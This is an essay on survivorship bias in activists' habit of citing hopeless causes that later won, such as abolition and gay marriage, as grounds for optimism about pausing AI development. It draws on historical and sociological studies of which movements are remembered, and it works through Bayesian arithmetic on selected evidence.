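# Survivorship Bias in Lessons Drawn from Lost Causes That Later Won

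## The argument from hopeless causes that won

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed some filter while ignoring the cases that did not. Someone who judges a style of investing by the funds still open today makes this mistake, because the worst funds have closed. People who work for unlikely causes can make it too. They look back at movements that seemed doomed and then won, above all the campaign against slavery, and conclude that their own movement has better prospects than its critics think. Those movements began as lost causes in the sense that informed people at the time gave them little chance of winning. (The Confederate "Lost Cause" myth is a separate subject.) Many other lost causes did lose and are now mostly forgotten, and what the famous victories can teach depends a good deal on them.

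Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, reason this way. One example is Holly Elmore's June 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society finds thinkable at a given time. Elmore organises PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause AI development. She remembers that in 2000 almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage, which the Supreme Court extended to the whole United States in 2015. She also remembers that when she began organising, the AI safety experts she knew in Berkeley told her a pause was "all but impossible, technically and politically". She answers that a pause, like many fights before it, will very likely "feel impossible until it feels inevitable".

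Elmore's precedents are gay marriage and civil rights. Others cite abolition. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman devoted the last of his four 2025 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, to AI and the technology industry. According to *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, an account from the Corporations and Society Initiative, the Stanford centre that co-hosted the lecture, he held up the fight against slavery as a model of people with different worldviews uniting behind something they hold sacred. He also warned Silicon Valley of a public movement as "unstoppable" as the temperance crusade against alcohol, which is an odd precedent, since Americans repealed Prohibition in 1933. But he told his audience that the future holds no guarantees.

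Joseph Miller, a supporter of the PauseAI protests, used the same material in an online argument in 2024. A commenter named Rudolf had suggested that people overstate the track record of populist activism, and cited environmentalism as a doubtful case. Miller replied that they could "play reference class tennis all day", then listed the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement, Gay Pride and the campaign to ban the American XL Bully, a dog breed that Britain had recently outlawed. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a present one, and Miller meant that each side can pick the set that suits its argument.

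### Why anyone needs the encouragement

Some people in AI safety think they will probably fail. Da Rui and Fournes, who write for PauseAI, a separate organisation from Elmore's, list the usual reasons for doubting that a pause is achievable in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), then reply to them. The reasons are that companies and governments have very strong incentives to keep going, the time available may be short, and the public has only begun to notice the problem. Da Rui and Fournes add that AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control such systems.

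*Fighting without hope* (Akash, 2023) describes a character called Carol, who gives her plan less than a 10 percent chance of working. She is frustrated with herself, and perhaps with her whole civilisation, and works hard anyway. Carol does not need to believe that she will win, but many people in her position would like to, and it is natural for them to look to past movements that faced similar odds.

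The argument from hopeless causes that won relies mostly on two historical episodes. Abolition took decades. Twelve men founded a committee against the slave trade in London in 1787, when British ships carried tens of thousands of captive Africans across the Atlantic every year. Parliament voted down the first bill in 1791, ended the British trade in 1807, and in 1833 passed an act to free most of the enslaved people in Britain's colonies. In the United States, emancipation came only with the Civil War and was completed in law in 1865.

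The revolutions of 1989, which hardly anyone had predicted, went much faster, at least at the end. Poland's communist government had outlawed Solidarity, an independent trade union, in 1982. In June 1989 it let Solidarity's candidates contest a limited number of seats in parliament, and they won all but one. East Germans breached the Berlin Wall in November. In December Czechoslovakia's parliament elected a new president, Václav Havel, a dissident playwright who had been in prison that spring.

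### The steps of the argument

Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Informed people once judged abolition (or gay marriage, or the end of communist rule in Poland) to have little chance of success.
2. Its supporters kept campaigning regardless.
3. They won.
4. Informed people now judge a pause on AI development, or some other goal of AI safety, to have little chance of success.
5. So its supporters should not let that judgement discourage them, because they may win too.

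The trouble is in the "may" of step 5, which can stand for claims of very different strength.

The argument may be meant to show only that winning is possible. One good example is enough for that, because it refutes the claim that lost causes never win. But few people make that claim. Elmore's Berkeley experts called a pause "all but impossible", which allows for an occasional surprise, so they could accept the whole history of abolition and keep their opinion.

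It can also mean that winning is reasonably likely, or at least more likely than pessimists suppose. Even a dozen examples can't establish this, because that requires knowing how many lost causes there have been and how many of them won.

The argument can also mean that the abolitionists won because they kept going for years after their prospects looked poor, and that people who persist now can expect to win too. Supporting this causal claim requires comparing movements that persisted with movements that gave up.

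A speaker who shows that victory is possible can easily leave an audience believing that it is likely, or that stamina will bring it about, without arguing for either. Elmore comes close to this at the end of her essay, when she writes that such a shift "has happened before and we must make it happen again". It has happened before, but that does not settle the persistence claim, which is that "we" can make it happen again by trying.

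### Diagoras and the portraits

Cicero told a story about this mistake in *On the Nature of the Gods*, in the first century BC. Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet of the fifth century BC, had a reputation as an atheist. A friend tried to convert him by pointing to the many paintings dedicated by sailors who had prayed to the gods in a storm and come home safely. Diagoras answered that there were no paintings of the people who had drowned in shipwrecks.

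His reply works even if every surviving sailor in the paintings really did pray. Only survivors could commission a painting, so the collection would look the same if prayer saved nobody. To learn whether prayer helps, the friend would have to find out how many sailors prayed and drowned, which the paintings don't show. The standard list of inspiring movements has the same gap, because it includes movements that persisted and won but not those that persisted and lost.

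Cicero tells a second, less often quoted anecdote about Diagoras. When Diagoras was at sea in bad weather, the crew decided that they had brought the storm on themselves by taking an atheist aboard. He pointed to the other ships struggling in the same storm and asked whether each of them was carrying a Diagoras too. The paintings leave out people who did the supposedly effective thing and got a bad result, whereas the crew overlooked ships that had the same result without the supposed cause. Testing the claim that persistence wins therefore requires looking for movements that persisted and lost, and also for movements that won quickly or for reasons that had little to do with persistence.

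Political scientists call the habit behind lists like Miller's selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain, here winning or losing. All five of Miller's movements got much of what they wanted. The list would be a good reply to someone who says that popular campaigns never work, but Rudolf's complaint was about their overall track record, and a list of only successes has no bearing on that. Rudolf's own single example, environmentalism, was not much of a sample either.

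Both of them needed a base rate, which here is the share of all lost causes that later won. That share is hard to measure, partly because nobody keeps a record of lost causes.

### Most winners, or most hopeless causes?

The invented figures below show how a list of winners differs from a base rate. In this example, a historian with perfect records lists 1,000 past causes, what informed people thought of each one at the start, and how it ended.

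| Verdict of informed people at the start | Won | Lost | Total | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 45 | 855 | 900 | 5% |
| Promising | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| All causes | 75 | 925 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

In this made-up world, informed people wrote off 900 causes as hopeless, and 45 of them, or 5 percent, won. Those 45 made up 60 percent of the 75 victories, so someone who studied only victories might well decide that expert pessimism is worthless. The percentages differ because the first divides by the number of hopeless causes and the second by the number of victories.

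Most of the winners in the table are hopeless causes because there are so many hopeless causes. They make up 90 percent of all causes but only 60 percent of the victories. The experts' judgments were informative, since a cause they thought promising was six times as likely to win as one they thought hopeless.

Suppose next that the historian finds a forgotten archive describing 9,000 more hopeless causes, all of which lost. The column of winners stays exactly as it was, and it is still true that 60 percent of winners once looked hopeless. But the chance that a hopeless cause wins has dropped from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. A reader who knows only the victories cannot tell which of these two worlds she lives in, however carefully she studies them. This is why adding another inspiring biography to the shelf does little for the claim that winning is likely. (How far one example should shift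 a person's estimate is a calculation of its own, and the answer is not quite zero.)

Elmore's slogan has the same gap. If a pause on AI is going to happen, it may well feel impossible until it feels inevitable, but it will also feel impossible now if it is never going to happen. The feeling therefore does not help predict whether a pause will happen.

### Elmore's reply: people forget how impossible it seemed

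Elmore's main point, however, is about a bias in the opposite direction. She thinks people underestimate the chance of change because they forget how unlikely past changes once looked.

Most people, she argues, form their moral opinions by gauging the culture around them rather than by reasoning from first principles. They remember where they stood relative to that culture, for example as "I've always been a more progressive person". When they later try to recall what they thought about gay marriage in 2000, they apply that self-image to today's standards and conclude that they were always in favour. She thinks they have sincerely forgotten feeling differently. She sees a benefit in this, because it lets a society treat the question as settled. The drawback is that old victories come to look like foregone conclusions and present obstacles look permanent.

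Elmore's evidence is mostly her own recollection of church and her parents' friends, so it cannot show how common the forgetting is, though the idea is plausible. If 15 of the 30 winners in the table's "promising" row are there only because later generations forgot how hopeless they had seemed, moving them to the hopeless row raises the share of hopeless causes that won from 5 percent to about 6.6 percent. The change is larger for the causes experts favoured, whose success rate falls from 30 percent to under 18 percent. A cause experts thought promising is then less than three times as likely to win as one they dismissed, down from six times. Elmore would be right that an expert's "impossible" deserves less deference than it gets, but more than nine in ten hopeless causes would still have lost.

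Da Rui and Fournes distrust the pessimists for a different reason. They call "a pause is impossible" a self-fulfilling belief, since people who are convinced that nobody can stop the race do not try to stop it. If that happens often, some causes in the table's "lost" column failed partly because informed people had said they would. This seems right for at least some causes, and it doesn't rely on famous victories. But it doesn't show how many causes lost mainly because of discouragement and how many would have lost to their opponents anyway.

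People can also misremember in the opposite direction from the one Elmore describes, because those who tell inspiring stories have a motive to make the beginning seem bleaker than it was. The historian Lawrence Goldman (2025), in *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, accuses Bregman of this. Goldman gives him credit for the lecture on British anti-slavery but objects to the next one, in which Bregman described the eight-hour day, votes for women and public education as "utterly fringe" ideas until the Fabian Society, a socialist group founded in 1884, took them up. Goldman replies that all three ideas had entered public debate in the 1860s and 1870s. He points out that elementary schooling was compulsory by the early 1880s and that members of parliament had tried to add votes for women to the 1867 reform bill. He objects more generally to treating history as "raw material for a message".

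If Goldman is right, some winners that people now remember as hopeless belong in the "promising" row, and moving them there would lower the success rate of lost causes, whereas Elmore's correction raises it. Either way, the only remedy is to check what informed people said about each cause at the time. That would put the winners in the right rows, but the 855 losers are harder to check because nobody wrote down the history of many of them.

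## Why some causes are remembered and others are not

A cause can drop out of memory at four points. People with a grievance may never form a movement. A movement that does form may leave hardly any trace in newspapers or archives. Later generations may not commemorate even a well-documented movement with anniversaries or statues. Finally, speakers looking for an example choose the few commemorated causes that suit their lesson. Lists like Miller's therefore contain only causes that got past all four points.

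In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) proposed a similar sequence. He thought silences enter history when people make sources, assemble archives, write narratives from those archives, and decide in hindsight what mattered. He warned that these moments overlap in real time. The four filters overlap too. But his sequence starts once something has happened, and many grievances never lead to an event, so the sorting has to begin a step earlier.

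### From grievance to movement

Sociologists who study social movements have mostly written about large ones, one at a time. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, Doug McAdam criticizes this as selection on the dependent variable. It makes movements look far more common than they are and hides the conditions in which they form. He and Hilary Boudet write in *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) that a newcomer who knew the United States only from this literature might picture its communities as "awash in protest activity".

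McAdam and Boudet tried to avoid survivorship bias by choosing places where a movement might be expected, whether or not one had appeared. They compared 20 American communities where developers wanted to build large energy projects. The federal government had judged the environmental risk of each project serious enough to require a formal review, so the danger was public knowledge. Forty years of theory about how movements arise would have predicted considerable opposition.

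Only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, and the movement was short-lived and tame. Residents of the 20 communities held 28 protests in total, 24 of them in the community with the movement. The protests led to no injuries, arrests or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

A study of twenty places facing one kind of project can't supply a rate for grievances in general, and a proposed power plant is a much milder provocation than slavery or a one-party state. The study's design matters more than the rate it found. McAdam remarks that local campaigns against projects such as incinerators and homeless shelters are everywhere in American life. That is compatible with his result, because a country with many unwelcome projects can have many campaigns even if most projects provoke none.

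McAdam also describes an older experiment by William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina, in which participants faced the grievance during the session itself. The researchers advertised for paid volunteers to discuss "community standards" and assembled 33 groups. Each group learned that an oil company was taking a petrol station away from its owner for supposed immorality. As the session went on, the person in charge increasingly pressed participants to make statements on camera that would help the company in court. By the end it was obvious that the research was a front. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

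McAdam attributes much of the difficulty of starting a protest to the participants being strangers. Protest usually starts among people who already belong to the same group, as it did in the black churches of Montgomery, Alabama, whose ministers made staying off the buses a Christian duty. Even there it took persuasion, since many observers had thought the black church was conservative. People with an equally good complaint but no such institution are less likely to start a protest, and if they never do, their cause is missing from later lists of defeats.

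This also affects the argument about persistence. Most people with a grievance never form a movement, so even a complete record of movements, including those that lost, is a poor guide to what happens to people who merely have a just complaint.

### From movement to record

Historians and sociologists learn about past protests largely from newspapers. *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (Oliver and Myers, 1999) compared local newspaper coverage with a year of police records in Madison, Wisconsin. The records showed 382 public events, of which 45 percent carried some message and the rest included athletic competitions and street parties. The local papers covered 32 percent of the 382. They were more likely to report events that were large, took place in the centre of town, involved conflict or had business sponsors. Since the police did not record every event either, the true share covered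 was presumably lower.

National news coverage of protests is sparse. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with reports in two leading newspapers and on three television networks, and found that the media covered only a small fraction of them. Distance and language reduce coverage further. *Which protests count?* (2023) found that, in five countries of the Middle East and North Africa, data collected from local sources included considerably more protests than most ready-made datasets, which rely mainly on English-language reports.

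A movement may hold dozens of demonstrations, so one going unreported may not harm its memory. An entire organisation going unreported is more telling. In *All the Movements Fit to Print*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2009) listed 1,247 American organisations that campaigned nationally in the twentieth century, then searched for each one in the *New York Times*. They found 298,359 mentions, but 300 of the organisations, nearly a quarter, had none.

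That quarter probably understates what is missing, because an organisation had to have left some record to make the researchers' list. They took names from earlier scholars' lists, more than 100 books, a directory of associations and newspaper headlines. As a check, they drew 100 organisations at random from the 677,043 that the American tax authorities had registered as exempt in 2006. They could locate 80, and only one, the Bowhunting Preservation Alliance, barely met their definition of a movement organisation. It had never appeared in the *Times*. One in 100 across the whole register would mean several thousand such organisations, although a single case is weak evidence for any total.

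Coverage was very uneven among the movements that did get into the paper. Labour unions and their federations took 36.3 percent of all mentions, and the African American civil rights movement came second with 9.8 percent. Amenta and colleagues found that a movement was in the news every day when it took disruptive action, had many members and organisations, and spoke for people who already benefited from a government policy. Having a friendly party in power was not part of the combination.

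Campaigns often have some success before they get heavy newspaper coverage. A campaign whose constituents already benefit from government policy is more likely to be mentioned often than an equally large and disruptive campaign whose constituents have gained nothing. Newspapers therefore tilt the record towards partial winners well before historians choose which causes to write about.

Reporters' taste for conflict works differently, since it also preserves a record of some causes that failed dramatically. The German-American Alliance, a mass organisation, drew heavy coverage when Congress investigated it during the First World War for opposing the war, and it folded soon afterwards. Its collapse was much better recorded than it would have been if the organisation had shrunk a little every year.

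### From record to commemoration

The Alliance also shows that heavy newspaper coverage does not guarantee that a cause will be remembered. In a 2023 talk for the School of Social Sciences at the University of California, Irvine, Edwin Amenta listed organisations that made big news in some year of the twentieth century and then largely vanished from public discussion. Among them were the League of American Wheelmen, a cyclists' association, and the Townsend Plan, which demanded generous pensions for the elderly in the 1930s. Amenta thinks the Townsend Plan helped to bring about Social Security, the American state pension. He also found that the Black Power movement had been in the news more than the civil rights movement, although monuments do not reflect this.

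Elizabeth Armstrong and Suzanna Crage studied the step from record to commemoration in *Movements and Memory*, a 2006 article about the Stonewall riots. In June 1969 the police raided the Stonewall Inn, a gay bar in New York, and patrons and neighbours fought them over several nights. Pride marches around the world still mark the date. Many people think of the riots as the start of the gay rights movement, but gay people had clashed with the police before, and Armstrong and Crage asked why those occasions had not become famous. They compared Stonewall with four events:

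| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| New Year's ball, San Francisco, January 1965 | Police photographed guests and made arrests at a fundraising ball for a group of clergy and gay activists. Ministers denounced them at a press conference. |
| Compton's Cafeteria, San Francisco, August 1966 | Transgender women and young people who lived on the street fought police at an all-night restaurant. |
| Black Cat, Los Angeles, January 1967 | Police beat and arrested patrons of a bar just after midnight on New Year's Eve. Several hundred people demonstrated in February. |
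| Snake Pit, New York, March 1970 | Police arrested 167 people at a bar. One of them, who feared deportation, jumped from a police station window onto a spiked fence and survived. Hundreds marched that night. |

Armstrong and Crage concluded that an event could enter collective memory only if activists judged it worth commemorating and had the mnemonic capacity, meaning the skills and resources, to create a lasting form of commemoration. Stonewall was the first event to meet both conditions.

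The two San Francisco events did not meet the first condition and largely lacked the second. Activists there treated the raid on the ball as police misconduct and fought it fairly successfully in court and in the press, but they had no custom of marking such events with an annual demonstration. The Compton's riot was even less likely to be remembered, because the city's established gay organisations cared about respectability, and the people who fought that night were poor and many of them sold sex. No newspaper is known to have reported the riot, and historians still don't know its exact date. The historian Susan Stryker came across it in the 1990s, in the programme for San Francisco's first Pride parade in 1972.

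Activists in Los Angeles thought the Black Cat raid mattered, as their demonstration shows, but they lacked the mnemonic capacity to commemorate it. The group that organised the protest was small and soon fell apart, and it had few connections with activists elsewhere who might have taken up the anniversary.

When the Stonewall riots began in 1969, New York already had activists with experience of organising annual protests. Gay activists from several eastern cities had picketed Independence Hall in Philadelphia every Fourth of July since 1965. Craig Rodwell, who owned a gay bookshop in Greenwich Village and had helped to start the pickets, called newspapers on the first night of the riots. That November, he and others persuaded a regional conference of gay organisations to replace the picket with a yearly march in New York on the last weekend of June, and to ask groups in other cities to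 do the same. In June 1970 people marched in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. A parade was cheap, enjoyable and easy to repeat each year.

The Snake Pit raid also met both conditions. But it came three months before the first march, when activists were already organising the Stonewall anniversary. They used the anger over the raid to recruit for that commemoration, and hardly anybody outside New York now knows the bar's name.

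Armstrong and Crage therefore argue that the movement's growth produced the Stonewall story, and they reject the story as an account of how the movement began. Groups in several cities had to exist before they could agree on a date to commemorate the riot. A reader who takes Stonewall as evidence that one spontaneous riot can launch a movement is partly reversing the order of events.

All five events that Armstrong and Crage compared belong to a movement that went on to win a great deal. Their comparison can explain why Americans remember one episode of that movement better than another, but it does not include movements that failed. Still, mnemonic capacity consists largely of things that a defeated movement tends to lose, such as offices, newsletters, money and a younger generation willing to turn up every year. The need for this capacity therefore seems likely to work against losing causes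 more strongly than it worked against the Black Cat.

### From commemoration to lesson

In his second inaugural address in 2013, Barack Obama named Stonewall alongside Selma, the Alabama town that became a landmark of the civil rights movement, and Seneca Falls, where a convention called for women's rights in 1848. An article from the American Historical Association describes this as adding gay rights to a liturgy of equality and activism. Three complicated struggles that included many defeats had become stages in a single story leading to the present.

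Seneca Falls came to be remembered in much the same way as Stonewall. Lisa Tetrault argued in *The Myth of Seneca Falls* (2014) that Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony promoted the convention as the origin of the women's movement only decades later, during a quarrel with rival suffragists over who should lead it. Their version became the accepted one, and their rivals became less visible in the movement's history.

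The English historian E. P. Thompson had described the general pattern half a century earlier, in the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Just before his famous phrase about rescuing poor working people from "the enormous condescension of posterity", he criticized what he called the "Pilgrim's Progress" orthodoxy, after John Bunyan's tale of a Christian's journey to heaven. Historians who followed it searched the years of the Industrial Revolution for pioneers of the welfare state or of socialism, and so read the period in the light of later concerns. "The blind alleys, the lost causes, and the losers themselves are forgotten", he wrote.

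Thompson wrote that the successful are remembered, meaning people "whose aspirations anticipated subsequent evolution". The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for all men, fit this description even though they lost in their own time. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839 and 1842 and brushed aside a last one in 1848. But Britain later adopted five of their six demands, so Chartism has a secure place in school textbooks. Equally persistent campaigners whose demands no later government adopted are much less likely to have such a place.

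Thompson's subjects were of the second kind. They included hand-loom weavers, whose trade was dying, and croppers, skilled finishers of woollen cloth who joined the Luddites in smashing the machines that replaced them. They also included the followers of Joanna Southcott, a prophetess who announced in 1814, at 64, that she would give birth to a messiah. Thompson conceded that their hopes may have been fantasies and their conspiracies foolhardy. He thought historians should study them anyway, because people's actions should not be judged only by whether later events proved them right.

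Thompson had another reason. "After all, we are not at the end of social evolution ourselves", he wrote, and he suggested that causes lost in England might yet succeed in Asia or Africa. Whether a cause counts as lost therefore depends on when it is judged. Dipesh Chakrabarty (2013), in *The Lost Causes of E. P. Thompson*, points out that Thompson counted himself among the losers, as an heir to a defeated tradition of opposition to capitalism. Chakrabarty allows that present-day China and India may not appear to justify Thompson's hope, but he does not think evidence alone can refute it.

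The choice of lessons also leaves out movements that were neither small nor defeated. Labour dominated the *New York Times*'s coverage of movements for a century, yet Elmore and Miller do not include it in their precedents for a pause on AI. According to the publisher's summary of Amenta and Caren's *Rough Draft of History*, scholars have also neglected movements that were once influential in public debate. Labour may be left out because a century of strikes and wage bargains, with gains and losses in most years, is hard to tell as the story of an impossible idea that became inevitable.

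### Remembered failures and forgotten victories

Thompson's remark that the losers are forgotten is false if taken literally. Many people who could not name a successful strike have heard of the Paris Commune, the Tiananmen protests and the White Rose.

The Paris Commune governed the city for 72 days in 1871, until the French army retook it and killed thousands of people. Its ending was extraordinary, and socialists continued to commemorate and study it. Karl Marx published a defence of it within weeks, French socialists began yearly processions in 1880 to the cemetery wall where soldiers had shot some of the last defenders, and the Bolsheviks studied its mistakes before and after they took power in Russia. Radicals proclaimed communes in Lyon, Marseille and several other French towns that same spring, but those collapsed faster and with less bloodshed, and few people outside France know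 of them.

The White Rose was a group of Munich students and one professor who wrote and distributed six leaflets against the Nazi government in 1942 and 1943. The government executed six members. Their leaflets did not weaken the regime, but Allied armies destroyed it two years later, so postwar Germans could honour the group as forerunners in Thompson's sense. Inge Scholl, whose brother and sister were among those executed, published a book about the group in 1952 that generations of schoolchildren have read.

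Otto and Elise Hampel, a working-class couple in Berlin, did something similar in the same years. They wrote more than 200 postcards urging Germans to resist and left them in stairwells, where most people who found one handed it to the police. The government executed both in 1943. They left no children and had belonged to no group. They are known today mainly because the novelist Hans Fallada received their Gestapo file after the war and based a novel on it. The novel reached a large English-speaking public only with a translation in 2009.

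Tiananmen is the hardest of these cases for Thompson, since the Communist Party that ordered the killings in June 1989 still rules China. Drama explains much of why the protests are remembered. Foreign television crews were already in Beijing to cover a visit by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and a press photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks became famous outside China. Security forces also killed protesters in Chengdu that week, with far fewer cameras present. The protesters' heirs were mostly abroad or in Hong Kong, where people held a large candlelight vigil every year from 1990 until the authorities banned it in 2020.

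In mainland China the government has suppressed nearly all commemoration. For *The People's Republic of Amnesia* (2014), the journalist Louisa Lim showed the photograph of the man and the tanks to 100 students at Beijing universities, and only 15 recognised it. So memory of the same defeat can be strong in one place and almost absent in another, depending on whether people are free to commemorate it.

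These failures share a violent climax and somebody left to tell the story. A campaign that holds meetings for 40 years, loses members and finally closes its office has neither. A test of persistence needs patient, undramatic failures like this, but they are the least likely to be recorded. The famous failures don't fill the gap. Speakers usually tell the story of the White Rose as a lesson about conscience, so an activist looking for reassurance about her chances of winning will not find the White Rose on a list of precedents.

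Victories can be forgotten too. Trouillot's main example is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in France's richest colony rose up in 1791 with little apparent hope of success, defeated the army Napoleon sent and founded an independent state in 1804. Trouillot argues that Europeans at the time found such a revolution unthinkable, so their accounts made it look insignificant, and later Western historians followed them. Historians have given Haiti far more attention since his book appeared, but people who cite abolition as an encouraging example still tend to mean the campaigners in London and Boston.

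A milder case is on Amenta's list of organisations that drew attention and then disappeared. Pauline Sabin, a wealthy Republican, founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929 to end the constitutional ban on alcohol. Nobody had ever repealed an amendment to the American constitution, and 13 of the 48 states could block the attempt. Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the ban, joked in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal took effect in December 1933. Sabin's organisation, which claimed more than a million members, disbanded that month, leaving nobody with a reason to commemorate the victory.

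## What a remembered victory says about the odds and about persistence

Abolition, as an example cited by campaigners, is a cause that neither failed nor was forgotten. How much the example should change a listener's estimate of the odds of success depends on how it reached her, and can be worked out with a short calculation.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. A person starts with odds between two hypotheses. She divides the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true by its probability if the second is true, which gives the likelihood ratio. She then multiplies her old odds by this ratio to get her new odds. If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change.

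*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example in which 50 of 100 highly able people succeed at something, as do 5 of 100 less able people. Someone who succeeded therefore has a 50 in 55 chance, or 91 percent, of being highly able. Highly able people are 10 times as likely to succeed, and this likelihood ratio turns even odds of being highly able into odds of 10 to 1. The change in the odds depends on the ratio between the two success rates, not the gap between them. If 95 percent of the able people and 50 percent of the others succeeded, the gap would still be 45 points, but the ratio would be only 1.9, and the 91 percent would drop to about 66.

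Suppose an optimist thinks 20 percent of lost causes eventually win, a pessimist thinks 1 percent do, and a listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. Real uncertainty covers many possible rates, but two are enough for the arithmetic.

### A random victory and a chosen one

Suppose the listener writes the name of every past lost cause on a slip of paper, draws one at random, and learns that the cause won. The optimist gave this a 20 percent chance and the pessimist 1 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 20. If she started with even odds between the two, the odds are now 20 to 1, and she should be about 95 percent confident that the optimist is right.

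Hardly anyone hears about abolition this way. Suppose instead that a speaker who wants to encourage an audience looks through 200 lost causes and tells the best story of victory she finds. If each cause wins independently with probability p, the chance that she finds at least one victory is 1 − (1 − p)^200. That is 87 percent if the pessimist is right and almost exactly 100 percent if the optimist is. Hearing her story therefore favors the optimist by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15, which raises the probability that the optimist is right from 50 to 54 percent.

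The number of causes the speaker could choose from makes the whole difference:

| Causes to choose from | Chance of finding a victory if 1% win | Chance if 20% win | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the optimist, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 9.3 | 90% |
| 50 | 39% | almost 100% | 2.5 | 72% |
| 200 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.15 | 54% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

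Two hundred is not a large pool, since Amenta and colleagues listed six times as many American movement organisations. Nearly everyone in the audience has also heard of abolition already. A listener who took it into account when she first learned about it should not revise her estimate of the odds again each time a speaker mentions it.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener has to update on the fact that the speaker reported those flips, so the probability that the coin is biased toward heads could be almost anything, depending on how she chose which flips to mention. If she decided in advance to report those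 three flips whatever they showed, the probability is 89 percent. If she reports three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three, it is about 59 percent. If she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6 percent.

The chosen victory still has a ratio slightly above 1. The blog post *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) gives the general reason, which is that an advocate with ordinary resources often cannot make a convincing case for something false. Her success is evidence only because, in the pessimist's world, a speaker who searches 200 causes finds no victory 13 percent of the time.

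People seem to be bad at making this correction, even after being told about the filter. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed online participants five companies that had reached billion-dollar valuations, among them Spotify and Uber. Each company had one founder who had finished college and another who had dropped out. Some participants saw only the graduates' names and others only the dropouts'. They then bet, for a one-dollar bonus, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to found such a company. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who had correctly answered that the examples were hand-picked and understood that other companies would decide the bet.

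Among participants who had seen examples of graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 47 percent of those who had seen no examples and 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts. Participants' confidence ratings also shifted a lot, which matters because a forced choice between two options can exaggerate a small change of mind by tipping people who are undecided. Many participants made up a causal explanation, and one they gave for the graduates was that finishing college takes persistence.

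In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes, even though the players were fully informed of how the data came about. The experiment did not involve political movements, but an audience at a rally gets much less warning than these players did.

### Working back from what people remember

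A speaker's search is one kind of filter. Collective memory is a looser one, because it lets some losers through. Let p be the share of lost causes that win, a the chance that people remember a winner, and b the chance that they remember a loser. The share of winners among remembered causes is then

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose that 5 percent of lost causes win (p), and that people remember 80 percent of the winners (a) and 2 percent of the losers (b). Out of 1,000 lost causes, 50 win and people remember 40 of them, while 950 lose and people remember 19. Winners make up 40 of the 59 remembered causes, or 68 percent. Someone who treated the remembered causes as a fair sample would think that about two in three lost causes succeed, when the true figure is one in twenty.

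The formula also works in reverse. The odds of winning among all causes equal the odds among remembered causes divided by a/b, the factor by which winners are more likely to be remembered than losers. Here the remembered odds are 40 to 19, or about 2.1 to 1, and a/b is 40, so the odds among all causes are about 0.053 to 1, or a 5 percent chance of winning, as before. The result is the same whether people remember 80 percent of winners and 2 percent of losers or 40 percent and 1 percent, because a/b is 40 in both cases.

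Statisticians do the same thing by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of getting into the sample. In the example, each remembered winner stands for 1.25 causes (1 divided by 0.8) and each remembered loser for 50, which recovers the original 50 winners and 950 losers. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) applies this to people who learn from others' visible choices, for instance on platforms that display purchases more often than decisions not to buy. It proves that, under some conditions, perfectly rational observers can use these weights to correct for the selection and eventually learn the truth.

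They need the right weights, though. If winners are 10 times as memorable as losers, a memory that is 68 percent winners implies that about 17 percent of lost causes win. If they are 100 times as memorable, the same memory implies 2 percent. Oliver and Myers could work out how much the Madison newspapers had missed because the police kept a separate list of events, but people thinking about lost causes usually have no such list. Some losers, such as the Paris Commune, are also far more memorable than others, so a single value of b is a simplification. And if people remember no losers of some kind, every remembered case of that kind is a winner whatever p is, and no weighting can correct for the missing losers.

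### When an example does inform

Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. Selected victories are sometimes very informative.

A single victory refutes the claim that lost causes never win, and it is also strong evidence against claims that come close to this. Suppose a pessimist puts the success rate at 1 in 10,000 and her opponent puts it at 1 percent. A speaker with 200 causes to search would have a 2 percent chance of finding a victory if the pessimist were right and an 87 percent chance if the opponent were, a likelihood ratio of 44. The same victory would hardly help distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of 20 percent, because the speaker would probably find a victory at either rate. Elmore's Berkeley experts called a pause "all but impossible". If they were generalising about unpopular campaigns and meant that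 one in 10,000 succeeds, the history of gay marriage is strong evidence against them, but it is barely evidence at all if they meant a few in 100.

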